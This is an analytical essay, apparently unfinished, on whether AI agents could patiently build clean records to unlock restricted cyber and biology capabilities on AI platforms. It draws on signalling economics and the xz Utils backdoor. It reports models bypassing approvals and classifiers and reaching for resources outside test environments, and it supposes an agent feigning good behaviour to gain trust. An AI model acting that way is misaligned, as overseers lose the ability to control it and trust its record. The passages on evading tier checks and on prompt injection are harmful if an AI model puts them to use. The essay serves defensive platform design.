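# Can AI Agents Game Access Tiers That Developers Earn by Reputation?

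## How platforms ration dangerous capabilities by tier

Companies that build large AI models sell the use of them through accounts with different permissions. A new customer can send only a limited number of requests per minute. A security firm that has passed a review can get help writing attack code, which the same company's model would refuse to write for a stranger. An access tier is a level of permission that the platform grants to a client once the client has met set conditions. The client is whatever sends requests through the account, whether a person, a fixed program or an AI agent (a model that plans and carries out a task over many steps with little supervision). The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the account acts and whom others can hold responsible.

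Platforms use tiers because some work is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Finding a flaw in a program, for example, is the first step towards either fixing the flaw or exploiting it. A model that refuses all such work leaves defenders without help, but one that accepts all of it also helps intruders. *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form OpenAI uses to vet security customers, gives this as the reason for vetting them. A request often looks the same whether it comes from a defender or an intruder, so the company tries to sort the customers.

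Platforms chose many of their conditions for access when building a good record took a person time and effort. An AI agent can build such records with little effort, on many accounts at once, and for as many months as its operator likes. Some of the conditions still seem to separate safe clients from unsafe ones. An agent can probably earn any access that a platform grants only for steady use and few errors. Conditions that require something an agent cannot produce by working longer, such as a real person's identity or a reviewer's approval, should be more reliable, although they are better evidence of who is responsible for an account than of what the account will do next.

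### Four kinds of evidence

Platforms judge clients on usage history, error rates, identity checks and human review. Usage history covers how long an account has existed, how much it has paid and how heavily it has used the service. An error rate is the share of a client's requests or jobs that fail, break a rule or draw a complaint. Platforms get both from the track record, the stored history of an account's age, payments, requests, errors and outcomes. An identity check, which banks call "know your customer", confirms that a real, named person or registered organisation is behind the account. In human review, someone at the platform reads an application and decides whether the applicant and stated purpose are credible.

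Platforms favor usage history and error rate because they can calculate both from their logs for millions of accounts at almost no cost. But a client produces both through its own behavior on the platform, so they are the first signals an agent could game. Identity checks and human review depend on facts outside the platform. They require applicants to give up some privacy and someone to spend time on the work, so platforms tend to reserve them for more important permissions.

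### Volume tiers

Volume tiers let a client use a service more, while capability tiers unlock riskier abilities or relax refusals. Discussions of "trusted" accounts often conflate the two, but whether an agent can game a tier depends heavily on which kind it is.

OpenAI's usage tiers limit the volume of use of its API, the interface through which programs reach its models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Rate limits* listed three paid levels, Build, Launch and Grow, with organisations moving up automatically as their total credit purchases passed each threshold. *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, an undated post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces an older scheme that had five paid levels and required clients to wait as well as pay.

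| Ladder | Tier | Total paid | Wait since first payment | Monthly usage limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Tier 1 | $5 | None | $100 |
| Older | Tier 2 | $50 | 7 days | $500 |
| Older | Tier 3 | $100 | 7 days | $1,000 |
| Older | Tier 4 | $250 | 14 days | $5,000 |
| Older | Tier 5 | $1,000 | 30 days | $10,000 |
| November 2026 | Build | $5 | None listed | $500 |
| November 2026 | Launch | $100 | None listed | $5,000 |
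| November 2026 | Grow | $500 | None listed | $200,000 |

The top tier of the current ladder requires $500, half as much as the top of the old one, and allows twenty times the monthly usage. The $500 buys credit that the client can spend on the service, so a client with real work to do loses nothing by moving up. The old ladder's thirty-day wait was its only condition that clients could not meet by spending money. It was weak protection against a patient operator, who could use a program to wait out the thirty days on a thousand accounts at once, but it did slow down anyone who needed a new high-volume account quickly. Neither ladder lists an error rate, an identity check or a review among its conditions.

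OpenAI sets rate limits to stop clients from flooding the service, share capacity fairly and keep the load on its servers manageable. These limits control how much an organisation can use. A Grow organisation can send the Astra, Sol and Terra models up to 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute, forty times the token allowance of a Build organisation. Permission to use a particular model is separate. OpenAI states that reaching a usage threshold does not grant access to every model, and some models have their own access requirements.

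The scheme's limits apply to an organisation and its projects, not to individual users, which affects what a track record can later prove. A single record can mix the work of several employees, some old scripts and a few agents, all sharing one reputation.

In August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offered scientists a great deal of cheap usage without unlocking risky capabilities. Its *Expanding support for scientists* opened a special plan to verified heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories and let any researcher apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Biologists and chemists, including verified laboratory heads, remained limited to the company's Opus models because its more capable Fable models blocked professional queries about biology and drug development.

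### Capability tiers for cybersecurity

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that both companies were limiting access to their models with the strongest hacking skills to selected users. OpenAI was already vetting researchers for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for its restricted Mythos Preview model, which more than 200 companies and governments had received by then. Anthropic had not yet set a date for a formal programme. Both companies now have formal programmes with published tiers.

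Capability tiers often differ in the safeguards around a model rather than in the model itself. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted clients. Fable will look for vulnerabilities in software, but its safeguards send several other tasks to the weaker Opus models, including penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and scanning compiled programs for flaws. Version 5.2 keeps this arrangement, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that teams whose legitimate work suffers from the rerouting can apply for adjusted safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap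 to tasks on which Fable's safeguards were triggered. Vetting thus gives a client very little extra general ability, but it does give access to the specific work that the safeguards would otherwise divert.

The capabilities that customers must earn access to can also change between versions. Among other capabilities, Fable 5 restricted vulnerability finding, which Anthropic opened to all customers in version 5.1 while keeping exploits behind the access tier.

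OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. The company recommends Blue to most security teams, for sorting reported vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that patches work. Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. OpenAI's help page for Daybreak lists what each tier does on each model, and it shows Blue lagging the newest models by a version or so. Blue reduces refusals on the models up to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models, it does so only inside an organisation that also holds Red approval. It changes nothing on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, where the client needs Red itself. The specialised Cyber models also require Red, and the strongest of them, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval that most Red organisations do not automatically have.

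Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) had a single level until October 6, when the company replaced it with Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. All three include the Mythos models, but the safeguards relax further at each level, allowing malware analysis at the first, exploit development at the second, and testing of the systems that run power grids or move money between banks at the third. A lone researcher who passes an identity check and describes credible defensive work can therefore use Anthropic's strongest model with safeguards relaxed for defensive work, whereas the same person holding Daybreak Blue would get standard refusals from OpenAI's newest models. Anthropic relies on its safeguards to separate defensive from offensive work within the tier, while OpenAI relies more on keeping its newest models out of the lower tier.

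| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Adults, companies, governments | Fewer refusals for defensive work, on models up to GPT-6 Sol and Luna | None stated |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Businesses and enterprises | Fewer refusals on the newest general models; GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | None stated |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, validation of vulnerabilities | No default limit |
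| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploits and other offensive tools | 75 users |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure; the most severe techniques | 25 users |

No tier removes every restriction. OpenAI confines Daybreak to systems that the client owns or has explicit permission to test, and some refusals remain even under Red. In all three of its tiers, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (overwhelming a system with traffic until it fails), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request that states a malicious intent, though this rule catches only people who disclose their intent. The programme does not change Anthropic's safeguards in other fields, so a power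 company's penetration testers face the same limits on questions about pathogens as anyone else.

Both companies also try to stop approved access from spreading. Daybreak customers may not resell their access, embed it in a product or pass it to outsiders. Anthropic asks security firms to get separate approval for each service they offer clients, and does not yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves. These limits exist because the company has checked only the approved customer, not the outsiders who might reach the model through that customer's account. Within an approved organisation, reduced refusals are off by default. An administrator has to assign them to particular people or projects, and for many uses of Daybreak someone must also turn them on for each request.

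Anthropic's caps on users serve the same purpose. An organisation that exceeds its cap in the developer console loses the programme's benefits in every workspace until it is back under the limit. But the caps count people, and one approved penetration tester can run many agents, so a limit of 75 users is a poor guide to how much offensive work an organisation will do under its approval.

### The equivalent in biology

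Platforms use a similar structure for the life sciences, though it is newer and generally stricter. One of OpenAI's two schemes, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, covers its ordinary models and admits only organisations. Applicants must show their identity, their affiliation, their authority to apply for the institution and a research purpose that fits its mission. They must also promise to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Approved uses include vaccine and diagnostic development, genomics, public-health work and supervised teaching.

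OpenAI provides its models with the most biological skill through GPT-Rosalind, which also has two tiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the Discovery tier supports everyday work such as reviewing literature, interpreting laboratory protocols and planning experiments, while the Research tier supports frontier biology with a stronger model. Clients approved for Discovery need a separate review for Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery clients more strictly than Research clients. This makes sense if the Discovery review is less thorough, because OpenAI would then know less about those clients. Buying a subscription does not give access to either tier, and clients may not use either tier to serve outside customers. OpenAI's earlier *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly offered less restricted service to select institutions that already had contracts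 with the company, after weighing indicators of governance and safety that included their biosafety controls.

Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The program gives life-science professionals access to Mythos under safeguards designed for research and development, and all other safeguards stay in place.

Researchers outside these two companies have also proposed tiered access in biology. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter's paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, draws on interviews with more than 20 experts. It proposes that access should tighten with the risk of the tool, and that developers should verify both a user's identity and the legitimacy of the work. It gives equal weight to a second principle, that security must not shut out responsible users who lack a famous institution. These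 principles conflict because small laboratories in poor countries very often lack evidence that is hard to fake, such as a long-established biosafety office.

### What spending and usage can still open

At OpenAI and Anthropic, paying and keeping a long clean record are not enough to unlock the riskiest capabilities. Anthropic does require a paid plan for its Cyber Verification Program, but OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees Daybreak access. Approval depends on identity, intended use, risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen the security of others. Anthropic does not list a period of good behaviour in Defense Access among the qualifications for Red Team Access. Most of the evidence it wants comes from outside the platform, in the form of professional certifications, accreditations or published work. An agent that sent harmless requests through a hundred accounts for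 a year would therefore still be unable to use any of them to write exploits.

Track records still matter at these companies because a client with a bad one can have its access restricted or ended, even where a good one earns it nothing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), for example, lets the company throttle, limit, suspend or terminate an account on suspicion of a violation.

Volume alone can also be dangerous. In distillation, an operator collects a strong model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them, and the copy may then circulate without the original's safeguards. Anthropic reports that operators often do this on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts. These accounts need only ordinary permissions, not a capability tier, so the price and speed of a volume tier also matter for safety.

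Anthropic's defence against distillation incidentally gives older accounts an advantage. With Fable 5.1, the company stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning, a combination that distillers had exploited. Anthropic temporarily exempted accounts opened before the release to avoid disrupting existing customers, and it will apply the rule to everyone with future models. Until then, an account's age determines whether it has this ability, without any review of its owner.

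Other platforms rely far more on a user's track record. Online marketplaces raise a seller's limits as completed sales accumulate, and Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, grants editing and moderation powers based on a reputation score. Businesses that build products on AI models must also decide how much access to give their own users. OpenAI advises them to consider reserving programmatic access, bulk processing and automated social media posting for "trusted customers", and suggests a hard cap or a manual review for users who exceed a set limit. It leaves them to decide what makes a customer trusted. A small company with no staff to review applications will be tempted to use the account age and payment history it already has. These businesses are therefore more exposed than the two laboratories to agents that earn their way into higher tiers, and a laboratory's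 careful vetting does not protect a business that relies on a weaker check of its own.

### Three threats that call for different evidence

"Unsafe client" covers three situations, and a check that works against one may be useless against another.

The most familiar threat is an agent that follows the instructions of a malicious person. The operator may want many disposable accounts, as distillers do, or a single account of high standing. Identity checks and review address this threat directly because they identify the operator and make it harder to return after a ban. Still, OpenAI does not expect its requirements for identification and professional information to prevent all misuse. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons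 development. Whatever those users intended, their activity alarmed the company even though they were scientists, which is much of what a reviewer looks for in biology.

An honest principal's agent can also fall under somebody else's control. An attacker may steal the account's credentials or use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. The platform's evidence is still accurate in these cases, since the company exists, the reviewer was right to approve it, and its record is clean. A high tier increases the risk because it gives attackers more reason to target the account. This is why the Cyber Verification Program's requirements also cover how clients handle their keys, devices and networks, even though these have nothing to do with the applicant's good faith. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be the most robust Claude model so far on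 an external test of prompt injection, but that comparison doesn't show how often a determined attacker still succeeds.

In the remaining case, neither the principal nor an intruder intends harm, and the agent pursues an aim of its own. There is some evidence for this, but it is modest. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 can still sometimes bypass approvals and the automatic classifiers that decide whether an agent may proceed without asking. It also reports that, when given an impossible task, the model tries less often than its predecessor to reach resources outside its test environment. This behaviour looks like cutting corners to finish a job, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a model has tried to spend months earning trust in order to abuse it. However, the company also says that its automated audit gives less visibility into very long work and settings with several agents,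 which is where agents would build track records slowly and in parallel.

Identity checks are much less effective against an agent with its own aims, because the named person is real, means well, and may know no more than the platform does about those aims. Human review has the same gap, because the reviewer assesses an organisation and its plans rather than the agent. Only the track record covers the agent's own conduct, but an agent that behaved well in order to reach a higher tier would leave the same record as one that behaved well because it valued doing so.

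## When a clean record is evidence of good intent

A platform that promotes clients for their clean records relies on three assumptions about people who mean harm: that they misbehave early, that behaving well is a greater burden for them than for honest clients, and that losing the account would hurt them. All three hold for a spammer who opens an account and abuses it the same afternoon. A patient AI agent can violate each assumption separately. It matters which one fails because a longer waiting period, for example, does little to stop an operator who doesn't mind losing the account.

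### Misbehaving early

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a clean record lowers the chance that a client is malicious. Suppose a platform has a million clients, of whom 1,000 are malicious. Its automatic filter mistakenly flags honest clients once in every 10,000 requests and flags careless abusers once in every 100. An honest client then has a 95% chance (0.9999⁵⁰⁰) of sending 500 requests without a flag, while a careless abuser has a 0.66% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰). About 950,000 honest clients and seven abusers would still have clean records. Among these clients, the malicious share is about one in 145,000, down from one in 1,000 at the start, and for many purposes the platform could reasonably promote them all.

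If half of the abusers are patient and behave exactly like honest clients until the platform promotes them, the filter flags about 24 of these 500, the same rate at which it wrongly flags honest clients. The other 476 keep clean records, as do three careless abusers. The malicious share falls only to about 0.05%, half its starting level, and more than 99% of the remaining abusers are patient.

| Patient share of all abusers | Malicious share after 500 clean requests | Malicious share after 5,000 clean requests | Patient share of remaining abusers after 500 |
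|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0007% | Practically zero | None |
| 1% | 0.0017% | 0.001% | 59% |
| 10% | 0.011% | 0.01% | 94% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 99% |
| All | 0.1% | 0.1% | All |

Requiring a longer record barely helps once most of the remaining abusers are patient. Raising the requirement from 500 to 5,000 clean requests removes the last careless abusers, but it removes patient abusers and honest clients in equal proportion. By 5,000 requests, the filter will have wrongly flagged 39% of honest clients at least once. The share of abusers who are patient therefore matters more than the length of the record, but a platform can't measure that share from its logs because patient abusers look like honest clients until they act.

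Malicious clients are probably more common among those who seek a high tier than among all clients with clean records. Suppose every malicious client with a clean record wants the higher tier, but only one honest client in twenty has a use for it. Even after the platform has filtered its clients for 500 requests, about 1% of the candidates would be malicious, ten times the share in the original population.

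The assumed error rate is also too low for security work. A penetration tester's requests look much like an intruder's, so a filter that catches intruders will often flag testers too. If it flags one in 100 of an honest tester's requests, fewer than one tester in 150 will get through 500 requests without a flag. Requiring a clean record would then exclude nearly all the people the tier is meant for, and they would be no more likely than careless abusers to have one.

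The calculation also wrongly counts every request as a separate test of the client. At the rate OpenAI allows in its highest usage tier, an agent could send 500 harmless requests in two seconds. Good behaviour is informative mainly when the client had something to gain by behaving badly, so a platform that receives 500 questions about spreadsheet formulas learns almost nothing about how the same client would use a tool that writes exploits.

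### The cost of behaving well

Economists have a general condition for when people can learn about someone from that person's choices. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, derived it for employers who cannot observe how productive applicants are and must judge them by their qualifications. A qualification separates more productive applicants from less productive ones only if it is easier for the more productive ones to get. If it is equally hard for everyone to get, applicants who face the same wages all make the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it.

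His example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. Reaching education level y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2, and the education doesn't make either group more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a set level, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* would raise a less productive worker's wage by 1 but cost y*, so that worker won't do it if y* is above 1. It would cost a more productive worker only y*/2, so that worker will do it if y* is below 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

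Now suppose the less productive group's cost halves, so that it is y/2 for everyone. Both groups will then meet a bar below 2 and neither will meet one above 2, so the employer can't separate them again by moving the bar. AI agents have roughly this effect on clean records. Someone intent on abuse used to give up profitable misuse while building a record, but an agent can keep up the harmless activity in the background while its operator does other things.

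Attackers still pay more than honest clients in the sense that they buy requests they don't need, but on OpenAI's current usage ladder this difference is at most about $500 for the top tier. An attacker may also value access far more than an honest client does, whereas in Spence's example both groups earn the same wage for the same education. A requirement works on a platform only if it costs attackers more than the misuse is worth to them and costs honest clients less than the access is worth to them. Even when a requirement separates the two groups, setting it higher than necessary is wasteful. Spence notes that raising the education requirement, y*, makes the more productive workers worse off and leaves the others unaffected.

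Time is harder for an attacker to buy. Spence counts time among the costs of a signal, but he uses the word "signal" only for attributes that a person can change. He calls the others indices and includes a person's age among them, because it changes regardless of what the person does. An account's age is similar, since no amount of money or computing power can turn a week-old account into a year-old one. But an operator can open an account long before needing it. An account's age is therefore an index for an operator who needs access today, and a signal that is fairly easy to produce for one who planned ahead.

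A track record might be evidence of competence or of intent, and the same paper helps to separate the two. In a footnote, Spence points out that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because one kind of ability may make it easier to acquire while another does not. A low error rate, for example, is evidence of competence because competent clients achieve it more easily than incompetent ones. It is hardly evidence of intent, since a skilled attacker finds it as easy to achieve as a skilled defender does. Competence may be most of what a business needs to know about when choosing an agent to handle its invoices. But for a tier that unlocks exploit writing, a low error rate among malicious clients is worrying, because the competent ones can do the most damage.

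Platforms may also be slow to notice that a clean record has become easier for abusers to earn. Employers in Spence's model revise their beliefs after each round of hiring, once they see how productive the new workers are, and stop when the results match what they expected. A platform that set its thresholds when nearly all abusers were careless will have seen its promoted clients behave well. Patient abusers will also behave well for as long as they wait, so the platform will keep seeing the results it expects even though its thresholds no longer work.

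### Losing the account

Even a client with bad intentions may behave if it has enough to lose. Call G the gain from one act of misuse and p the chance that the platform catches it and closes the account. R is the replacement cost, meaning what the operator would have to spend to get another account of equal standing. V is the value of everything else the operator expected to do with the old one. Misuse pays when:

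G > p × min(R, V)

The smaller of R and V matters because a banned operator can choose the cheaper option, either replacing the account or doing without it. Suppose a company expects to earn $50,000 through its account but could replace it with an equally trusted one for $600. If the platform catches half of all misuse, the company's expected loss is $300 rather than $25,000, so any misuse worth more than $300 is profitable.

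| Case | Chance of being caught | Replacement cost | Future value | Misuse pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap replacement | 50% | $600 | $50,000 | $300 |
| Perfect detection | 100% | $600 | $50,000 | $600 |
| Costly replacement | 50% | $10,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| No replacement possible | 50% | Unlimited | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Operator with a single target | 50% | Unlimited | $0 | $0 |

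When accounts are cheap to replace, even perfect detection raises the threshold by only $300. The platform gains much more from making accounts harder to replace, up to the point where a replacement costs more than the account is worth. Beyond that point, only better detection or a more valuable account raises the threshold.

The formula contains no deterrent for an operator who wants the account for a single attack and has no use for it afterwards. Lenders call this pattern a bust-out, in which a borrower builds up good credit in order to default on as much as possible. The only remaining deterrents are consequences outside the account, such as prosecution, and the cost of building the record. The formula leaves out that cost because the operator has already paid it by the time of the misuse, but it does affect the earlier decision to start. A $600 record would do little to deter an attack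 worth $100,000.

The formula also assumes that whoever decides to misuse the account bears the loss. If an intruder takes over an honest company's agent and misuses it, the company gets banned. The company is also banned if the agent misuses the account for an aim of its own, though the agent loses too if keeping the account serves that aim. A valuable account therefore gives the company a reason to supervise its agent closely, but may not deter the agent itself.

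An honest owner can also change when someone offers enough money. *Is Your Browser Extension a Botnet Backdoor?* (Krebs, 2021) describes a company called Infatica that paid developers of browser extensions (small programs that add features to a web browser) to include its code. The code routed the traffic of Infatica's customers through the browsers of people who had installed the extension, hiding where the traffic came from. Infatica looked for extensions with at least 50,000 users and offered $15 to $45 a month for every 1,000 active users, so the smallest qualifying extension could earn its developer $750 to $2,250 a month. Krebs explains that a popular extension takes up a lot of its developer's time and offers few other ways to earn money. In the formula, G was considerable and V was close to zero. The developers' good records were genuine, but a calculation that sorts clients into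 honest and malicious types at the outset leaves out people who start out honest and later accept such an offer.

### Starting small

If a malicious client will eventually misbehave, the platform can try to make it do so while little is at stake. The economist Joel Watson developed this idea under the name "starting small". His *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other's motives, choose the stakes of their relationship together and can each betray the other at any time. If the stakes begin low and rise gradually, a partner who would not benefit from long-term cooperation may prefer to cheat early. Watson gives the example of arms treaties, in which countries usually disarm in phases because a country that made a huge reduction at once while the other cheated would face disaster. *Starting Small and Commitment* shows that, in theory, two good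 partners can come to cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

However, the stakes must rise slowly. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses a manager who gives a worker more or less responsibility in each period. If the worker cooperates, both earn payoffs proportional to that responsibility. If the worker betrays the manager, the worker takes a one-off gain, also proportional to the responsibility, and the relationship ends. Workers who gain more from betraying once than from cooperating for ever will eventually betray the manager, who can influence only the timing. If responsibility grows quickly, these workers behave well until the stakes are high.

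A simplified version of their condition shows roughly how slowly access must grow for an attacker to strike early. It assumes that the attacker gets nothing from ordinary use and gains from misuse in proportion to their level of access. Waiting another month is then worthwhile if access grows by more than the attacker demands for the delay. An attacker who demands 20% more for each month of waiting will strike early only if access grows by less than 20% a month, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 13 months. For an attacker who demands only 2% a month, the same increase must take nearly ten years. Starting small works because attackers are impatient, but an AI agent need not have any impatience beyond what its operator gives it.

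Actual tier systems raise limits much faster. OpenAI's older system raised a client's monthly usage limit a hundredfold in thirty days, and the current one raises it four-hundredfold with no listed wait. Access to capabilities is even harder to increase gradually. A platform can let a client make 2% more requests, but it is hard to see what 2% more permission to write exploits would mean. Moving up a capability tier usually gives a client a large increase in access all at once, which is what a patient attacker waits for.

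*Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) tested how large such a jump should be. Pairs of people played two rounds of a game in which each could either keep some tokens or give them to the other player, who received three times as many. Together they earned most if both gave, but each earned more by keeping. In an earlier experiment by two of the three authors, a computer divided the stakes between the rounds at random, and players earned most in total with about a third of the stakes in the first round and two thirds in the second. In the new experiment, the players proposed the division themselves. They gravitated towards the same one and cooperated more than players who had been assigned it by the computer.

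Larger second rounds did worse, since almost anyone will cooperate in a first round that costs next to nothing if doing so leads to a lucrative second one. Andreoni and colleagues call such early cooperation "cheap talk". The two-to-one ratio comes from a two-round laboratory game, so it can't be used to set the exact height of an access tier, and the players were people, some of whom would have cooperated out of principle. The mechanism should still carry over. If the next tier up is worth a hundred times as much, a hundred harmless requests in the lowest tier are weak evidence of good intent.

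### The xz Utils backdoor

The best-documented case of patient reputation building comes from XZ Utils, a set of open-source file-compression tools that volunteers maintain and many Linux systems depend on. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, gained control over it and then inserted a hidden backdoor. On several widely used versions of Linux, it would have let the attacker run any command on other people's computers without logging in.

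*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack day by day. Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch on 29 October 2021, and more followed that still look fine in hindsight. By 30 December 2022, after 14 months, Jia Tan could add code to the project directly. The backdoor went in on 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch. Andres Freund, a software developer, warned the public 35 days later, on 29 March.

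A platform that judged Jia Tan by the record alone would have been wrong for 28 months, and a longer probation would only have postponed the mistake. The record also took a lot of work to produce. According to a course blog at the University of Calgary, Jia Tan contributed 404 sets of changes and 48,000 lines of code as co-maintainer, compared with 283 sets and 10,000 lines from Lasse Collin, the founder. The work was probably a greater burden for the attacker than for an enthusiast who enjoyed it, as Spence's condition requires, but the difference was too small compared with the value of a way into a large number of Linux machines. The attacker also had little to lose, because they could abandon the name Jia Tan once it had served its purpose.

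The record was sound evidence of competence. Jia Tan was a capable maintainer, and Collin needed one. In June 2022 he wrote that long-term mental health issues had limited his ability to look after the project, and he reminded people that it was an unpaid hobby. Two other correspondents, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, had been complaining about slow progress and pressing him to hand over to someone new. Their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, and the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that they were probably fakes created for this purpose. If so, the attacker was already planning to take control in the spring of 2022, and was not an honest volunteer who later became malicious.

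Promotion also weakened the checks on Jia Tan's later work. The Intercept (2024) notes that, as co-maintainer, Jia Tan no longer needed anyone's approval to add code. In March 2023, Jia Tan published a first release and changed the settings of an automated testing service so that it sent its bug reports to Jia Tan. The backdoor was inside binary test files, which reviewers had little reason to read closely. Each promotion therefore made misuse more rewarding and harder to catch. Platforms can weaken checks in the same way by monitoring their most trusted clients less, as OpenAI does in its biology programme. This would be dangerous if clients earned that trust through a clean record rather than a thorough review.

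### Browser extensions that turned on their users

Browser extension stores are a closer parallel to an AI platform, because a large company approves the extensions and one publisher can offer many. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported on a group it calls ShadyPanda, whose extensions had accumulated more than 4.3 million installations over seven years. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a mid-2024 update turned five of them, with about 300,000 installations between them, into spyware that could also download and run new code every hour. Three of the five had operated legitimately for years. One of the five, Clean Master, had at some point held Google's "featured" and "verified" badges. It ran legitimately for five years, according to Koi, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*.

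Patience explains less of this than the headline figure suggests. About four million of the installations were of five other extensions that the group had published on Microsoft's store around 2023, and WeTab alone had three million of those. Extensions that had been clean for years therefore accounted for at most about 7% of the total. The Hacker News adds that the attackers may have inflated the download numbers to make the extensions look more trustworthy, in which case some of the record was fake.

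The group's other extensions were less restrained. In 2023 it published 145 extensions that posed as wallpapers and productivity tools and secretly claimed commissions on their users' online purchases. By early 2024 it was also redirecting searches and collecting cookies. Many of these extensions disappeared from the stores within weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine, while Clean Master stayed up. This resembles the Bayes example, with a single operator behind both kinds of abuser. The stores removed many of the careless extensions, while the patient ones continued to improve their records.

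In a later investigation, Koi followed web addresses that the extensions shared and found more than 100 others linked to ShadyPanda. Nine were actively malicious. Koi describes over 85 more as "dormant sleepers", which have clean code and good reviews but which it expects to turn malicious in an update. Koi infers this from their connections to the group, and it has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells a product that monitors extensions after approval. Still, the connections were strong evidence about who controlled the extensions, and the stores could not have found that evidence in any single extension's record.

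Long patience seems to be rare. The security company Malwarebytes calls waiting for years "exceptional" in *“Sleeper” browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices*. Attackers often don't need to wait nearly that long. Koi describes one extension that stayed harmless for three days, long enough to pass the store's review, then activated on only about a tenth of page loads. Criminals also continue to profit from popular extensions. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) covers 19 malicious ones that researchers at the security company Socket identified.

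The rarity of patient attackers is only partly reassuring. Security companies can count them only after they act, which leaves out any who are still waiting. And in the Bayes example, patient abusers made up most of the malicious clients who passed, even when they were only 1% of all abusers.

### What patience costs when AI does the work

Koi says such campaigns are rare because most attackers cannot sustain the funding and organisation needed to keep dozens of legitimate extensions going for years. Much of the expense is the labour of fixing bugs, answering users and keeping up with browser changes. AI agents can do a growing part of this work, so they probably bring long campaigns within reach of smaller and poorer groups. This is a forecast based on how the xz Utils and ShadyPanda campaigns worked, neither of which is known to have depended on AI.

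As a rough estimate, suppose Jia Tan's work took half of one programmer's time for 28 months, and a full-time programmer cost $10,000 a month. The campaign would have cost $140,000. If an agent could do the same work for $500 a month, the cost would fall to $14,000. The agent would still need 28 months if the platform required that much elapsed time, but it could complete a required number of jobs or requests much faster than a person could. Platforms that still want a track record to be hard to build should therefore give more weight to elapsed time and less to the amount of activity.

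Waiting exposes an attacker to events outside their control. Six days after the xz backdoor went in, a developer proposed a change to another piece of Linux software that would apparently have defeated the attack. The developer didn't know about the backdoor and was only trimming unnecessary dependencies. Developers had mentioned the change in late January, and the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* reports speculation that the attacker saw it coming and rushed. On AI platforms, the access an attacker is waiting for can also lose its value. An operator who had spent months earning permission to look for vulnerabilities with Fable would have wasted the effort once Anthropic opened that ability to everyone.

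Investigators can also find waiting accounts through their links to other accounts. ShadyPanda's operators ran several extensions through the same web addresses, and once Koi had connected a few of them, it could trace extensions that were not yet malicious. The longer an operator holds clean accounts, the more chances investigators have to find such a link.

These risks add up even if each is small. If there is a 3% chance each month that something ruins the plan, only 43% of plans survive for 28 months, compared with 91% for three months. The risk also makes a perfectly patient agent act as if it were impatient, because a gain next month is worth 3% less than the same gain today. The platform can make starting small more practical by deliberately increasing the risk, for instance by re-examining old accounts whenever it learns of a new pattern of abuse. But at 3% a month, it would still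 have to spread a tenfold increase in access over about six years. The risk would need to be much higher to support a ladder that honest clients would tolerate.

An operator who has aged several accounts at the same time doesn't have to start over when one is banned, because another is ready immediately.

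## One operator behind many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one operator runs many false accounts, called Sybils, that pose as independent participants. A platform can limit these attacks only by asking each account for something that one operator can't easily supply a thousand times. Waiting time is useless for this, and money helps less than you would expect from the listed prices.

### Telling a thousand clients from one

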